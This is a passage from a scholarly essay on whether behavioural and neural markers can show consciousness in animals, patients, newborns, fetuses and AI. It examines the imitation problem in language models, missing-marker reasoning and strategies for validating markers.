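Language models raise a different difficulty. In *What Has Feelings?*, Andrews and Birch (2023) call it the gaming problem. A language model learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. People write about what hurts, what they would give up to avoid it and how they feel afterwards. By learning these patterns from its training text, a model can produce many of the things we would normally take as signs of feeling.

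A model can game a marker without intending to deceive anyone, because training alone could produce the behaviour. In a text-based game, for example, a model might be able to win more points by choosing an option that, according to the instructions, causes it pain. A model that gives up points to avoid the pain appears to make a motivational trade-off, one of the eight criteria applied to crabs and octopuses. But human characters in stories and conversations often make choices like that, so a system that continued the text plausibly would often make them too.

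A crab that gives up a good shelter to escape a shock may have an unconscious mechanism for avoiding harm, which is the worry that Mason and Lavery raise, but it isn't copying people. A parrot that had learned to say "that hurts" would be closer to a language model, because it would be repeating what people say. We would pay more attention to whether the parrot guarded its wing than to what it said.

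A more subtle test is hard to protect from the same problem, because once researchers publish a list of markers and examples that satisfy them, later models may train on those too. A model's denials are also unreliable. If its developers have trained it to say that it has no feelings, it will tend to say so whether or not it has any. *Steps forward to synthetic consciousness measurement* (2026) counts imitation of emotion and of talk about oneself among the main obstacles to measuring consciousness in AI.

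None of this is evidence that language models aren't conscious. The problem is most serious for behaviour described in detail in the training text, and less serious for features of a model's internal organisation, which the model isn't directly trained to reproduce.

### Markers in small artificial agents

Looking inside a system avoids the problem of imitation, but engineers can also deliberately build a marker into it. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small artificial agents with components that several theories connect with consciousness, then removed or disturbed those components to see what changed. The agents acted in simple simulated environments, which they perceived as a 7-by-7 grid, and learned by copying a program that supplied the correct actions.

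One type of agent had a version of a global workspace, made up of four memory slots whose contents were available to the part that chose actions. Another also had a self-model, a component that monitored the workspace and the intended actions and supplied the information for the agent's confidence judgements. Phua compared these with agents that had neither component.

| Theory behind the marker | What Phua did | What happened |
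|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theories | Disabled the self-model | The agent still did the task about as well, but its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones |
| Global workspace theory | Switched off the workspace | Measures of how widely information was available collapsed |
| Integrated information theory, indirectly | Disturbed the agents and measured the complexity of what followed | Complexity was lower in the workspace agent than in the simpler agents |

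Phua calls the first result "synthetic blindsight" because the damaged agent, like a person with blindsight, could perform a task without being able to tell when it was right. The comparison suggests that confidence is a poor proxy for experience in a machine. A monitoring component can distinguish correct from incorrect decisions because someone designed and trained it to, and removing it removes that ability. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have had an experience and then lost it.

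The workspace result is less clear. Workspace theorists expect "ignition", a sudden change in which information confined to part of the brain becomes widely available. Phua's abstract describes a gradual decline as the workspace got smaller, but the introduction describes similar results at every size except zero. Either way, switching a component off completely is a weak test of ignition, because removing almost any important part of a program can cause a collapse. The agents also filled their memory slots in a fixed order, so pieces of information did not compete for access to the workspace.

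The complexity measure is adapted from one that researchers use on people. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response, which is usually complex in someone who is conscious and simpler in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Adding a workspace to Phua's agents lowered their score on the adapted measure, so a researcher who treated both a workspace and high complexity as markers would have got conflicting results. Phua concludes that complexity measures may not transfer straightforwardly from brains to engineered systems.

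If these agents aren't conscious, simple versions of a workspace and of self-monitoring aren't sufficient for consciousness, even together. Phua says that the agents aren't conscious and that the study concerns only access to information, but the experiments don't test whether the agents are conscious. Most people will agree with Phua because the agents are so small and simple. Someone who thought a very simple workspace was enough for consciousness would have to disagree, and the agents' behaviour couldn't prove them wrong.

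A workspace theorist is more likely to say that four memory slots aren't a real workspace. That is reasonable, because the agents lack the competition that many versions of the theory require. But a researcher who then claims to find a workspace in a bee or a language model has to show that it meets the same higher standard. If the standard is low enough for a small program to meet, finding a workspace is weak evidence of consciousness, at least in machines.

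Ordinary software can also show markers that passed Mason and Lavery's test. A program can easily keep information for more than two seconds, learn an arbitrary action through rewards and decline to answer when its confidence is low. If we added simple programs to the subjects we presume aren't conscious, working memory, operant learning and some forms of self-report would become red herrings too.

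Even if a machine can show a marker without being conscious, the marker could still be useful evidence in fish. A programmer can give a machine working memory regardless of how animals acquired it, so the machine shows only that working memory doesn't logically require experience. To interpret the same ability in a fish, we need to know how likely evolution was to produce it without experience. We can't learn that from a small program, or from a decerebrate rat, because the rat's remaining brain evolved as part of a whole one.

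## Why consciousness may be present without the marker

A person can also be conscious without having the marker. The best-documented cases are patients with severe brain injuries. To judge whether such a patient is aware, doctors usually begin by asking the patient to do something.

### Patients who follow commands only in brain recordings

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. Staff tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. They also gave commands such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. At the bedside, 241 patients neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly. The recordings showed that 60 of those 241 (25 per cent) were carrying out the task.

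The 241 patients included some whom doctors already considered slightly conscious, because they did things like following an object with their eyes. These patients made up 53 per cent of the 60 who passed. *Can she hear me?* takes a figure of up to one in four from this mixed group and applies it to patients diagnosed as awake but unresponsive. The percentages that Bodien and colleagues report imply that about 28 of roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state passed, or a fifth.

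The share also varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks. Many of the patients had survived for months and had access to a research hospital, so they may have been in better condition than most. The 25 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the worldwide rate. But even a few such patients show that a conscious person can fail to respond to commands.

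One could object that the brain recording is only another marker, and that these patients might have processed the words unconsciously, since unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands. But these tasks required patients to understand an instruction, remember it and keep up the mental activity for minutes. A brief automatic reaction to the word "tennis" wouldn't produce that result.

The difficulty of the tasks also makes the brain response easy to miss. Of the 112 patients who did follow commands or speak at the bedside, only 43, or 38 per cent, showed the response. In small studies of healthy people, 70 to 100 per cent did, so some people who were certainly conscious failed the test. In patients who had both functional MRI and EEG, the two results agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

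Suppose a doctor gives an unresponsive patient a 0.4 probability of being conscious. If unconscious patients never pass the test, and conscious but unresponsive patients pass as often as the 112 responsive patients did (38 per cent), a failed test lowers that probability only to about 0.29. Applying the 38 per cent rate to unresponsive patients is a guess, because they may differ from those who can already respond.

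Bayne and Shea point out in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* that verbal report and deliberate control of behaviour are difficult, if not impossible, to use as measures with infants and people with brain damage. A ten-month-old can't describe a pain or raise a hand on request, but few people would conclude that the baby feels nothing.

Neither giving a verbal report nor following commands is necessary for consciousness, even in humans. A baby hasn't learned to talk yet, and a patient's injury may have prevented movement without destroying understanding. In these cases, we can explain why the marker is missing and look for other signs that we know from healthy adults. With a fish or a snail, we don't know which human signs to expect.

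### A theory of consciousness or of human consciousness

Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, observes that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals and machines, which are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture as humans. He calls this the specificity problem. Branding frames it as the question of whether a theory built on human evidence is a theory of consciousness in general or of consciousness in humans.

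The question matters because of multiple realisation, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same mental state in different systems. Branding compares it to opening wine. Someone who had studied only corkscrews might conclude that every bottle opener needs a screw, but a device that pumps air under the cork also works. She would have mistaken a requirement of corkscrews for a requirement of all openers.

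She could fix the theory by trying every gadget on a bottle, sorting the ones that work into types and working out how each type operates. A researcher can't fix a theory of consciousness this way, because to cover every type of conscious system she would need to know which systems are conscious, and to know that she would apparently need the theory. Branding calls this circle the "Distribution Catch-22".

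He draws partly on Schwitzgebel (2020), who asks in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* whether anyone could determine if one ordinary animal is conscious. A garden snail has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system and about a quarter of a million outside it, mostly in its tentacles. It balances eating against mating according to how hungry and aroused it is. Snails can also learn indirectly. After experimenters paired the smell of apple with the smell of pear, and then the smell of pear with the taste of carrot, the snails showed more feeding behaviour when they smelled apple.

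Suppose we learned that human consciousness involves three features. A snail might have rough counterparts of all three, and Schwitzgebel asks how we could tell whether they were close enough. Some theories require feedback in the nervous system. Snails have some, but it doesn't fully match the feedback in humans during either conscious or unconscious processing. Other theories require information to be widely available, and information does travel widely through a snail's nervous system. Researchers could disagree about whether the snail is conscious, depending on whether they emphasised the similarities or the differences. Snails can't help to settle the question by reporting their experiences, as people can.

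Birch's dilemma of demandingness for workspace theory involves the same circularity. To apply the theory to animals, researchers have to decide which parts of the human workspace a conscious animal could lack. To decide that, they would first have to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious.

Researchers could escape the circle more easily if everyone agreed on a good range of cases to start from. They could build a theory on those cases, then gradually extend and revise it. Schwitzgebel allows that this might work for species close to us, but he thinks theorists' starting assumptions differ too much for it to work in general. Most people reject theories that say protons are conscious or dogs are not, because those claims seem absurd. They are using their assumptions about who is conscious to choose a theory, so someone with different assumptions can reasonably choose another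 one.

This is a strong argument against claiming to know that a snail isn't conscious. It is weaker against the same claim about a monkey, since the species-specific theory may well apply there. Branding himself points out that a theory based on humans applies to any creature with the features it describes. Prinz, for example, thinks that mammals, birds and even insects probably meet the condition set by his attention theory, but that fish, reptiles and cephalopods might not. He doesn't conclude that these animals are unconscious, because researchers may not have studied them enough and they might be conscious by some other mechanism.

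There may be no definite fact about whether some animals are conscious. Birch argues elsewhere that this follows from one version of materialism, on which consciousness is a physical property but we can't find out which one by analysing the concept. Several properties might occur together in every fully conscious human but separately in other animals. If nothing about our concept of consciousness picks out one of them, an animal with only some of these properties would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely non-conscious, so no marker could give a correct yes-or-no answer.

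### Key's argument that fish don't feel pain

The neuroscientist Brian Key concludes that fish do not feel pain because they lack a cerebral cortex. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2014) objects that people readily attribute pain to any animal that responds to harm much as they would. He thinks fish respond by reflex. *Fish and Consciousness* (Cocks, 2015) summarises a later paper in which Key points out that only humans can report pain, and that there is compelling evidence that activity in the cerebral cortex generates human pain.

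Put simply, the argument is:

1. Pain in humans requires certain structures in the cortex.
2. Fish don't have those structures.
3. So fish don't feel pain.

We can't conclude that an animal without a cortex feels no pain unless pain in every animal requires what human pain requires. Evidence from people can't establish that. Damage to someone's cortex might abolish pain because the human brain processes pain there, even if a fish's brain processes it somewhere else.

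Defenders of the reply from multiple realisation want to say that fish could plausibly feel pain without a cortex, but presumably not that anything that reacts to damage could. Michel argues in *Fish and Microchips* that nobody can find a non-circular criterion for separating the plausible cases from the implausible ones. A critic of Key can therefore say that fish might feel pain without a cortex, but she can't use that possibility to show that they do.

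Some defenders of fish pain go further. Manzotti suggests that very different neural structures may produce the same type of pain, and that nearly identical structures may produce different types. That would defeat Key's argument, but it would also weaken the case for fish pain. If neural structure made no difference, a fish's nociceptors and their pathways to the brain would no longer be evidence of pain. Anyone who counts those as markers has to accept that similarity to humans matters to some extent, so a large difference should count against fish pain to some extent.

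Key could improve his argument by looking at what the cortex does rather than where it is. Even if several structures could produce pain, they might all have to perform the same kind of processing, such as comparing a damage signal with a model of the body. If research showed that no part of a fish's brain did this, a defender of fish pain might still be right, but would need a reason to think that pain can arise from different processing as well as different anatomy.

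As it stands, the argument about the cortex can lower the probability that fish feel pain, but can't exclude it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that pain always requires a cortex, and a 0.6 probability that fish feel pain if it doesn't. Her overall probability that fish feel pain is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Key's conclusion holds only if the probability that pain always requires a cortex is close to 1, and the human evidence doesn't justify a figure that high.

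### The symmetry and asymmetry views

Researchers disagree about whether a missing marker can be evidence against consciousness. On what Branding calls the symmetry view, an animal probably isn't conscious if good experiments show that it lacks enough of the markers. On the asymmetry view, finding markers can be evidence of consciousness, but failing to find them isn't evidence either way. He argues that people's positions depend partly on how they think researchers should identify markers.

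| How researchers identify markers | The view this suggests | Why | How someone could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a theory of consciousness | Asymmetry | A theory based on humans may miss other ways of being conscious | Deny multiple realisation, or find a way to build a theory that covers every type |
| By analogy with humans | Asymmetry | The features that make us see a mind may be typical only of minds like ours | Show that those features are representative, or find negative markers |
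| From the function of consciousness | Symmetry | Experiments can show that an animal doesn't perform the function | Deny that consciousness has the same function in every species |

The first row is the argument from multiple realisation. The second relies on the selection bias described earlier. Branding traces this bias to evolution, since people may have evolved the ability to recognise minds in order to deal with complicated primate societies. He compares markers of this kind to a metal detector that responds to gold but not to titanium, so a lack of response doesn't show that there is no metal in the ground.

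The third row seems to avoid both problems. The philosopher Walter Veit proposes that consciousness evolved to help animals choose between competing actions. Hermit crabs seem to face this kind of choice when looking for a shell. They pick heavier shells in stronger currents and accept a worse shell if experimenters shock them in a better one. They also swap a good shell for a poorer one that fits through the narrow exit of a maze. If consciousness exists to make such choices possible, an animal that never makes them probably isn't conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt used similar reasoning to conclude that roundworms and flatworms lack consciousness, partly because these worms don't seem to make trade-offs or give themselves painkillers.

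But it is hard to establish that consciousness has the same function in all species. Branding compares consciousness to keratin, which forms scales and claws in reptiles and hooves and fur in other animals. Biologists learned this by finding keratin in many species and studying what it did in each. To do the same for consciousness, researchers would first need to know which species have it.

A defender of the symmetry view could reply that the function really belongs to access consciousness, and that access and experience always occur together. Tests of access would then also show where experience is absent. Branding notes that this reply would be difficult to defend without a general theory of consciousness, which the function-based approach was supposed to avoid.

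Consciousness can also aid an ability without being necessary for it. According to Birch's facilitation hypothesis, conscious perception of a stimulus aids certain kinds of learning. An animal might have conscious perception but lack the memory that this learning also needs, just as a person can have good eyesight and still be unable to read. Branding associates Birch with the symmetry view, and Crump, Birch and others do say that sentience is "unlikely" if good research shows the other markers to be absent. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, however, Birch says only that the case for consciousness is weak when researchers find one or two abilities from the cluster, which doesn't amount to a case against consciousness.

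Branding himself reaches asymmetry by all three routes. He thinks that consciousness may be multiply realised, that our starting markers are probably biased, and that nobody has established a uniform function for consciousness. He adds that Andrews, his main example of the asymmetry view, doubts the markers available now but technically accepts symmetry in the long run, because she expects a mature theory to be able to rule out consciousness in some animals.

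### Negative markers

Negative markers, features whose presence counts against consciousness, would let researchers who argue by analogy exclude some animals. The philosopher Michael Tye relies on something similar. Under his rule, if an animal behaves as we do in the same circumstances, and pain causes our behaviour, we may infer that pain causes the animal's behaviour too, unless we have a "defeater". A defeater is a reason to think that something in the animal is incompatible with that explanation.

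Tye asks us to imagine a man who behaves normally all his life but turns out after his death to have had no brain. That discovery would undermine our belief that he was conscious. Tye thinks learning that *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons should similarly undermine a belief that the worm is conscious, despite its fairly sophisticated behaviour.

Birch asks how we could know what counts as a defeater. Tye denies that lacking a cortex is one, citing children born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers say they recognise people and respond emotionally. Critics object that these children often have some cortex left. Supporters of midbrain theory use the same disputed evidence. If it were good enough to show that consciousness doesn't require a cortex, it would also support a theory of consciousness that researchers could apply to animals directly. Tye's approach would then lose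 the advantage of not depending on such a theory.

Birch also thinks Tye has no principled basis for his treatment of insects. Tye finds no defeaters in bees, although a bee's brain differs from ours in far more than the lack of a cortex. To decide that these differences don't matter but the worm's small number of neurons does, we would need some account of the minimum requirements for consciousness.

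This is close to Andrews's complaint that people who use negative markers assume they already know what kind of nervous system consciousness needs. For instance, someone who treats the lack of a central nervous system as a negative marker may be assuming that consciousness serves to combine and broadcast signals, and that only a central nervous system can do this.

Neuron counts illustrate how hard it is to draw a line. The worm has 302 neurons, a garden snail has 60,000 in its central nervous system, and an ant or fruit fly has about 250,000. Schwitzgebel points out that the human gut has about half a billion, as many as the brain of a small mammal, but it isn't clear that the gut is conscious. So the arrangement of neurons presumably matters as well as their number, and people disagree about which arrangements support consciousness.

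The objections from Birch and Andrews work well against treating a negative marker as decisive, but they are less convincing against treating it as weak evidence. Suppose a researcher gives the worm a 0.1 probability of being conscious before she learns how many neurons it has. She divides her confidence equally between theories on which 302 neurons are too few for consciousness and theories on which the number doesn't matter. If learning the number doesn't change her confidence in the theories, her probability falls to 0.05. She can make this update without knowing which theory is correct, as long as she thinks that having so few neurons makes consciousness less likely on some theories and no more likely on the others.

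A defeater in Tye's sense may also be weaker than a negative marker, because it can remove a reason to believe in consciousness without giving us a reason to deny it. For example, if we found that someone had been controlling Bob's body by radio, his conversation would stop being evidence that he was conscious. To treat the worm's small nervous system as evidence that it is not conscious, and not just as a reason to discount its behaviour, we need to think that conscious animals are less likely than non-conscious ones to have so few neurons.

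### Why a missing marker must count for something

The strict asymmetry view, on which a missing marker tells us nothing at all, conflicts with the consequence of Bayes' rule noted earlier, that a marker's absence must lower the probability of consciousness if its presence would raise it. The likelihood ratio shows why. Let *a* be the probability that a system has the marker if it is conscious, and *b* the probability that it has the marker if it isn't. Finding the marker raises the probability of consciousness only if *a* is greater than *b*. But then 1 − *a* is smaller than 1 − *b*, so the likelihood ratio for a missing marker is below 1:

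(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*) < 1

This holds for any prior between 0 and 1, but only when researchers have established that the marker is absent, not when they haven't tested for it.

The effect can be tiny, though. Suppose that the prior is 0.2, that 5 per cent of conscious species have the marker and that 0.5 per cent of non-conscious species do. Among 1,000 species:

| | Have the marker | Lack the marker | Total |
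|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Not conscious | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |
| Share that are conscious | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Finding this marker raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.71, while establishing its absence lowers it only to 0.19. There is a general limit on how far the probability can fall:

P(conscious | no marker) ≥ P(conscious) × (1 − *a*)

If only 5 per cent of conscious systems have a marker, failing to find it can lower the probability that a system is conscious by at most 5 per cent of its prior value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by 0.95, the probability that a conscious system lacks the marker, and then divides by the overall probability of finding no marker, which can't be more than 1. For such a marker, the asymmetry view, that a missing marker is no evidence against consciousness, is almost correct.

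Andrews compares tests for sentience to a COVID test. Branding objects that a negative COVID test makes infection less likely, and prefers his own comparison to a metal detector. But a detector's silence can also make metal less likely. If the detector picks up gold but not titanium, and the ground might contain either, silence makes gold less likely, and so makes it less likely that there is any metal at all. We would learn nothing from silence only if we already knew that any metal there must be a kind the detector can't pick up.

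Something like that happens in hospitals. A completely paralysed patient has zero probability of raising a hand, whether conscious or not, so a doctor who knows about the paralysis learns nothing from the missing response. This doesn't rescue the strict view, because raising a hand was never a possible source of evidence for that patient.

Defenders of asymmetry can retreat to the claim that missing markers never justify concluding that an animal isn't conscious, however much they lower the probability. Multiple realisation gives them a good reason. Suppose the prior of 0.2 combines a 0.15 probability that a species is conscious in a familiar way, which always produces at least one of our markers, with a 0.05 probability that it is conscious in an unfamiliar way, which produces none. Suppose also that non-conscious species have none of the markers. If researchers establish that every marker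 is missing, they rule out the familiar kind of consciousness. The probability that the species is conscious falls to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.06, and no further test for the familiar kind can lower it.

A second researcher might also start with a 0.2 probability that the species is conscious, but assign only 0.001 of that to the unfamiliar kind of consciousness. After the same tests, her probability that the species is conscious would be about 0.001. She could reasonably say that it isn't conscious, while the first researcher could not. Since they would agree about every experiment, their conclusions would differ only because they disagree about how likely consciousness is to take a form that the markers can't detect.

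## Whether markers can be validated without knowing who is conscious

Both of those researchers also need to know how reliable their markers are. A test's sensitivity is the share of conscious systems that pass it, and its specificity is the share of non-conscious systems that fail it. To estimate either figure, researchers need cases whose status they already know, as they would for an influenza test. Bayne and colleagues point out that anyone who could identify those cases independently wouldn't need a test for consciousness.

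Both figures can also differ between populations. Bayne and colleagues think that following commands has high specificity in people but may not have it in some AI systems. So even a marker with an excellent record in human patients would need new evidence before anyone relied on it in a fish or a machine.

### Contrasts within people who can report

Researchers usually start with adults who can describe their experiences, and compare conscious with unconscious perception. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients while words flashed on a screen. They masked some words so that the patients didn't consciously see them. Several areas of the cortex still processed the masked words, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but without coordinated activity between distant areas. When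 the patients saw a word, four distinct neural signs appeared together, and each is a candidate marker.

This method can show how well a signal separates seen words from unseen ones in people. Lau and his colleagues object that the signal might reflect stronger processing rather than experience. The patients were also conscious throughout, so the comparison doesn't include anyone without any experience. Studies of sleep, anaesthesia and coma come closer to including such people, though some sleepers dream. Researchers have studied the global effect with both kinds of comparison.

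### The global effect

Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities*, based a test on the assumption, found in some models of consciousness, that actively keeping a perception in mind over time requires consciousness. If someone has heard AAAB many times, AAAA breaks the pattern even though all its tones are the same. A mechanism that compared each tone only with the one before would detect nothing unusual. To detect the break, the brain has to remember whole groups of tones for several seconds.

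Experimenters also reverse the rule, making AAAA common and AAAB rare. Each sequence is then expected in one part of the experiment and unexpected in the other, so a difference between the sounds themselves can't explain the result.

An odd tone within a group produces an early response in the auditory cortex, whether or not the person is paying attention. A break in the pattern across groups produces a later response across much of the brain, but only in people who are attentive and aware of the break. Bekinschtein and colleagues also tested eight patients who couldn't communicate, and only conscious patients showed this later response. A follow-up with 49 patients found the same.

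Pupil dilation after a break in a pattern of tones seems to require noticing the pattern, not just being conscious. In *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation*, people's pupils widened only if they could report that there was a pattern. People who had missed it showed the effect once the experimenters told them about it and asked them to count the breaks. Someone who is wide awake and hears every tone can therefore lack the effect, so its absence is weak evidence against consciousness.

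The patient results also depend on the diagnoses researchers used to decide who was conscious. *Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* puts the rate of initial diagnostic errors at about 40 per cent when no expert has examined the patient. About 15 per cent of patients whom experts diagnose as vegetative still show neural evidence of being at least minimally conscious.

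Suppose that 100 patients are diagnosed as vegetative but 15 of them are conscious. A perfect marker would be present in only those 15. A researcher who trusted the diagnoses would count them as false positives and conclude that the marker was wrong about 15 per cent of unconscious patients.

Errors in diagnosis can also make a marker look better than it is. A conscious patient who is deaf can't follow a spoken command or hear a break in a pattern of tones. The bedside examination and the test for the global effect could both miss the patient's consciousness, and the researcher would record their agreement as a success for the marker.

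### Newborns and fetuses

Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, played similar patterns to babies while recording the magnetic fields their brains produced. They obtained usable recordings from 20 babies, aged 13 to 59 days. Their brains responded to an odd tone within 200 to 400 milliseconds. Only babies in an active state, which the researchers inferred from a highly variable heart rate, showed a late response to a break in the longer pattern.

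This link with the active state came from an exploratory analysis, and it is hard to interpret because babies' heart rates are more variable both when they are awake and in active sleep, the newborn form of the sleep in which adults often dream. Moser and colleagues note that sleeping adults don't show signs of learning the longer pattern. If some of the babies were asleep when they showed the late response, the marker may not work in newborns as it does in adults.

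The signal is also different in babies. Moser and colleagues planned to look for the late response between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last tone, whereas the adult response typically begins at around 300 milliseconds. They treat the slower wave as the adult response's counterpart because the two have many properties in common. This is reasonable, but researchers had to decide what would count as the marker in babies before they could look for it. All the babies had heard the same sounds between one and four times before birth, as participants in a fetal study, so the experiment doesn't show how newborns respond to a completely unfamiliar pattern.

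Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2021), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, tested 56 healthy fetuses between weeks 25 and 40 of pregnancy. *Auditory Rhythm Encoding during the Last Trimester of Human Gestation* reports that the fetuses learned the longer pattern only after week 35. Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues, in *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (2023), take this kind of evidence to suggest that newborns and 35-week fetuses are conscious.

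But *Auditory Rhythm Encoding* interprets the timing as part of a gradual improvement in how fetuses process rhythm and other nested patterns. On that interpretation, week 35 is roughly when the brain becomes able to do the task, and consciousness could begin earlier or later. Choosing between the two interpretations would require other evidence about when consciousness begins, which is what researchers wanted the marker to provide.

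Bayne's own doubts about using the effect in infants lead him to say, in The Transmitter, that researchers need a principled way to identify which populations a marker applies to. If only a theory of consciousness can provide one, he says, the marker approach turns into the theory-heavy approach. AI shows why he wants such a principle. A programmer could write a few lines of code that stored the last ten groups of tones and raised an alarm when a new one didn't match. The program would detect the break in the pattern perfectly, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was conscious.

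### Michel on calibration without a perfect standard

Scientists have improved other instruments without a perfect one to check them against. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, thinks consciousness researchers can do the same. He is replying to sceptics such as Irvine, who argue that researchers regard people's reports as the only valid way to detect conscious perception. If so, there is nothing to check the reports against, and preferring one way of collecting them over another is arbitrary.

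Michel's model is the thermoscope, an early device for comparing temperatures. Scientists first checked thermoscopes against their own sensations of hot and cold, although they knew these were often wrong. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in warm water. The water can't be both, so the sensations are unreliable here. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation in ordinary cases and didn't give contradictory results in cases like this one, so scientists had good reason to trust them more than the sensations they had started from.

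In experiments on conscious perception, a person might have to say whether a briefly flashed shape was a square or a diamond, and then whether they saw it or guessed. Researchers can assess consciousness from how well the person identifies the shapes, or they can also use the answers about seeing and guessing. Michel compares the two methods with the help of two principles:

- The better someone sees something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
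- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

The first principle gives us some reason to trust performance as a sign of consciousness. But people with blindsight perform better than chance while saying that they see nothing, and by the second principle we should usually believe them. A method that uses reports is therefore better than performance alone if it agrees with performance in ordinary cases and gives the right answer about blindsight. This argument works even if both principles have exceptions.

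Researchers can also model a method's likely errors. In an experiment by Fleming and Dolan, people judged whether a masked string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. A low bet might mean that the person hadn't consciously seen the letters, but it might also mean that they hated losing £5. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse bettor would behave, and the participants behaved like the loss-averse one. Other researchers then developed versions of the test designed to reduce this problem.

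Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness prevents researchers from calibrating their methods, not that they have finished doing so. That is a good answer to sceptics about experiments on adult humans. It helps less with the distribution question, because a fish can't report whether it saw a shape.

Bets offer a partial way round this. Michel describes an experiment in which rats judged the orientation of a pattern, then either waited for a sugar pellet, which came only if they had been right, or started a new trial. Waiting is a kind of bet, so researchers can compare the rats' confidence with their accuracy, as they do with people. Researchers can also check whether people's confidence goes with the experience they report, but they have to assume that rats' confidence goes with experience. That assumption is open to doubt because Phua's artificial agents made useful confidence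 judgements, and there is no known reason to think they experienced anything.

### The iterative natural-kind strategy

*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that Michel doesn't fully answer the sceptics, and that researchers can fill the gaps by treating consciousness as a natural kind. The members of a natural kind, such as samples of gold, share an underlying nature and aren't grouped together just for convenience or because they look alike.

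Bayne and colleagues recommend a strategy of this sort after finding two alternatives too limited. Researchers can defend a new test as a version of one that people already accept. For example, a patient who imagines playing tennis on request is following a command, even though only a brain scan reveals it. But this defence takes the accepted test for granted and gives no reason to use it in a new population. Researchers can instead derive the test from a theory, but they need tests to justify the theory, which is the circle that Branding describes.

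The iterative natural-kind strategy accepts that tests and theories depend on each other, and revises both as evidence comes in:

1. Researchers apply several tests to adults who can report their experiences, and give the most trust to tests that agree with the reports and with one another.
2. They apply these tests to a neighbouring population, such as patients with severe brain injuries, and add any new tests that suit it.
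3. They see which tests still agree, and revise their confidence in each test, including their confidence in it for the original population.
4. They use the revised figures as the starting point for a population further from the original one.

If researchers find an underlying feature that explains why the first tests agreed, they also have a reason to extend those tests beyond people who can talk. Scientists developed thermometers in a similar way, starting from simple judgements, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice. Thermometers still agree with most of those judgements, but scientists can now use a reading to correct someone's sense of how hot something is.

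Bayne and colleagues illustrate the strategy with five imaginary tests. Tests 1 to 4 agree well in adults who can report, while test 5 can't be used on them. The researchers then try all five on three neighbouring populations:

| Population | Tests that agree with one another | Tests outside that group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| B | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| C | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |

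Tests 2 and 4 agree everywhere, so a researcher would presumably trust them most in less familiar cases, and trust test 5 least. This is sensible if all the conscious beings are conscious in the same way. But test 5 could be the only one that detects an unfamiliar kind of consciousness, in which case it would be valuable because it disagrees with the others.

Agreement is also harder to measure in some populations than the table suggests. Two tests can only be correlated if their results vary. If every bee in a hive is conscious, differences between individual bees' results will reflect things like age, hunger and skill at learning. Researchers would do better to compare the same bees when awake and under anaesthesia, but they would have to assume that anaesthesia removes any experience a bee has, rather than only stopping it from responding.

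When tests disagree about one individual, the disagreement can be evidence about the tests. Suppose a patient imagines things on command but shows no sign of following the story in a film clip. Bayne and colleagues suggest asking which error is more likely, given what we know about each test. A patient can easily lose track of a story while conscious, but is unlikely to follow commands while unconscious. So it is probable that the patient is conscious and that the story test misses some conscious people.

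### What counts as nearby

The strategy requires researchers to decide which populations are closest to adults who can report. Bayne and colleagues say that a newborn baby is closer than an adult octopus on some measures, but that the octopus might be closer on others. The baby belongs to our species, while the octopus might be closer in what it can do.

The order matters because tests that do well in one population start with an advantage in the next. A researcher who goes from adults to babies will come to trust tests of brain activity, since babies can't do much. One who goes from adults to octopuses may come to trust tests of flexible behaviour, since an octopus brain is so unlike ours. If both then turn to bees, they could start with different favourite tests and reach different conclusions, even though each followed the strategy carefully.

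Theories of consciousness also affect how systems are ordered by their closeness to us. A midbrain theorist would consider many vertebrates close because they have similar structures beneath the cortex, while a workspace theorist would look for a similar way of sharing information. Bayne and colleagues hope that the question will become clearer as researchers learn which mechanisms produce consciousness in people. Until then, anyone applying the strategy has to rely partly on a theory to choose a measure of closeness. Bayne and colleagues think that AI systems and organoids are clearly further from us than babies, patients or our close animal relatives.

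They also accept that starting with humans favours tests of human-like experience. They reply, in part, that nobody yet has evidence that consciousness comes in several fundamentally different kinds. This isn't very reassuring, because a researcher who starts with human markers and loses confidence in tests that conflict with those markers would be unlikely to find such evidence.

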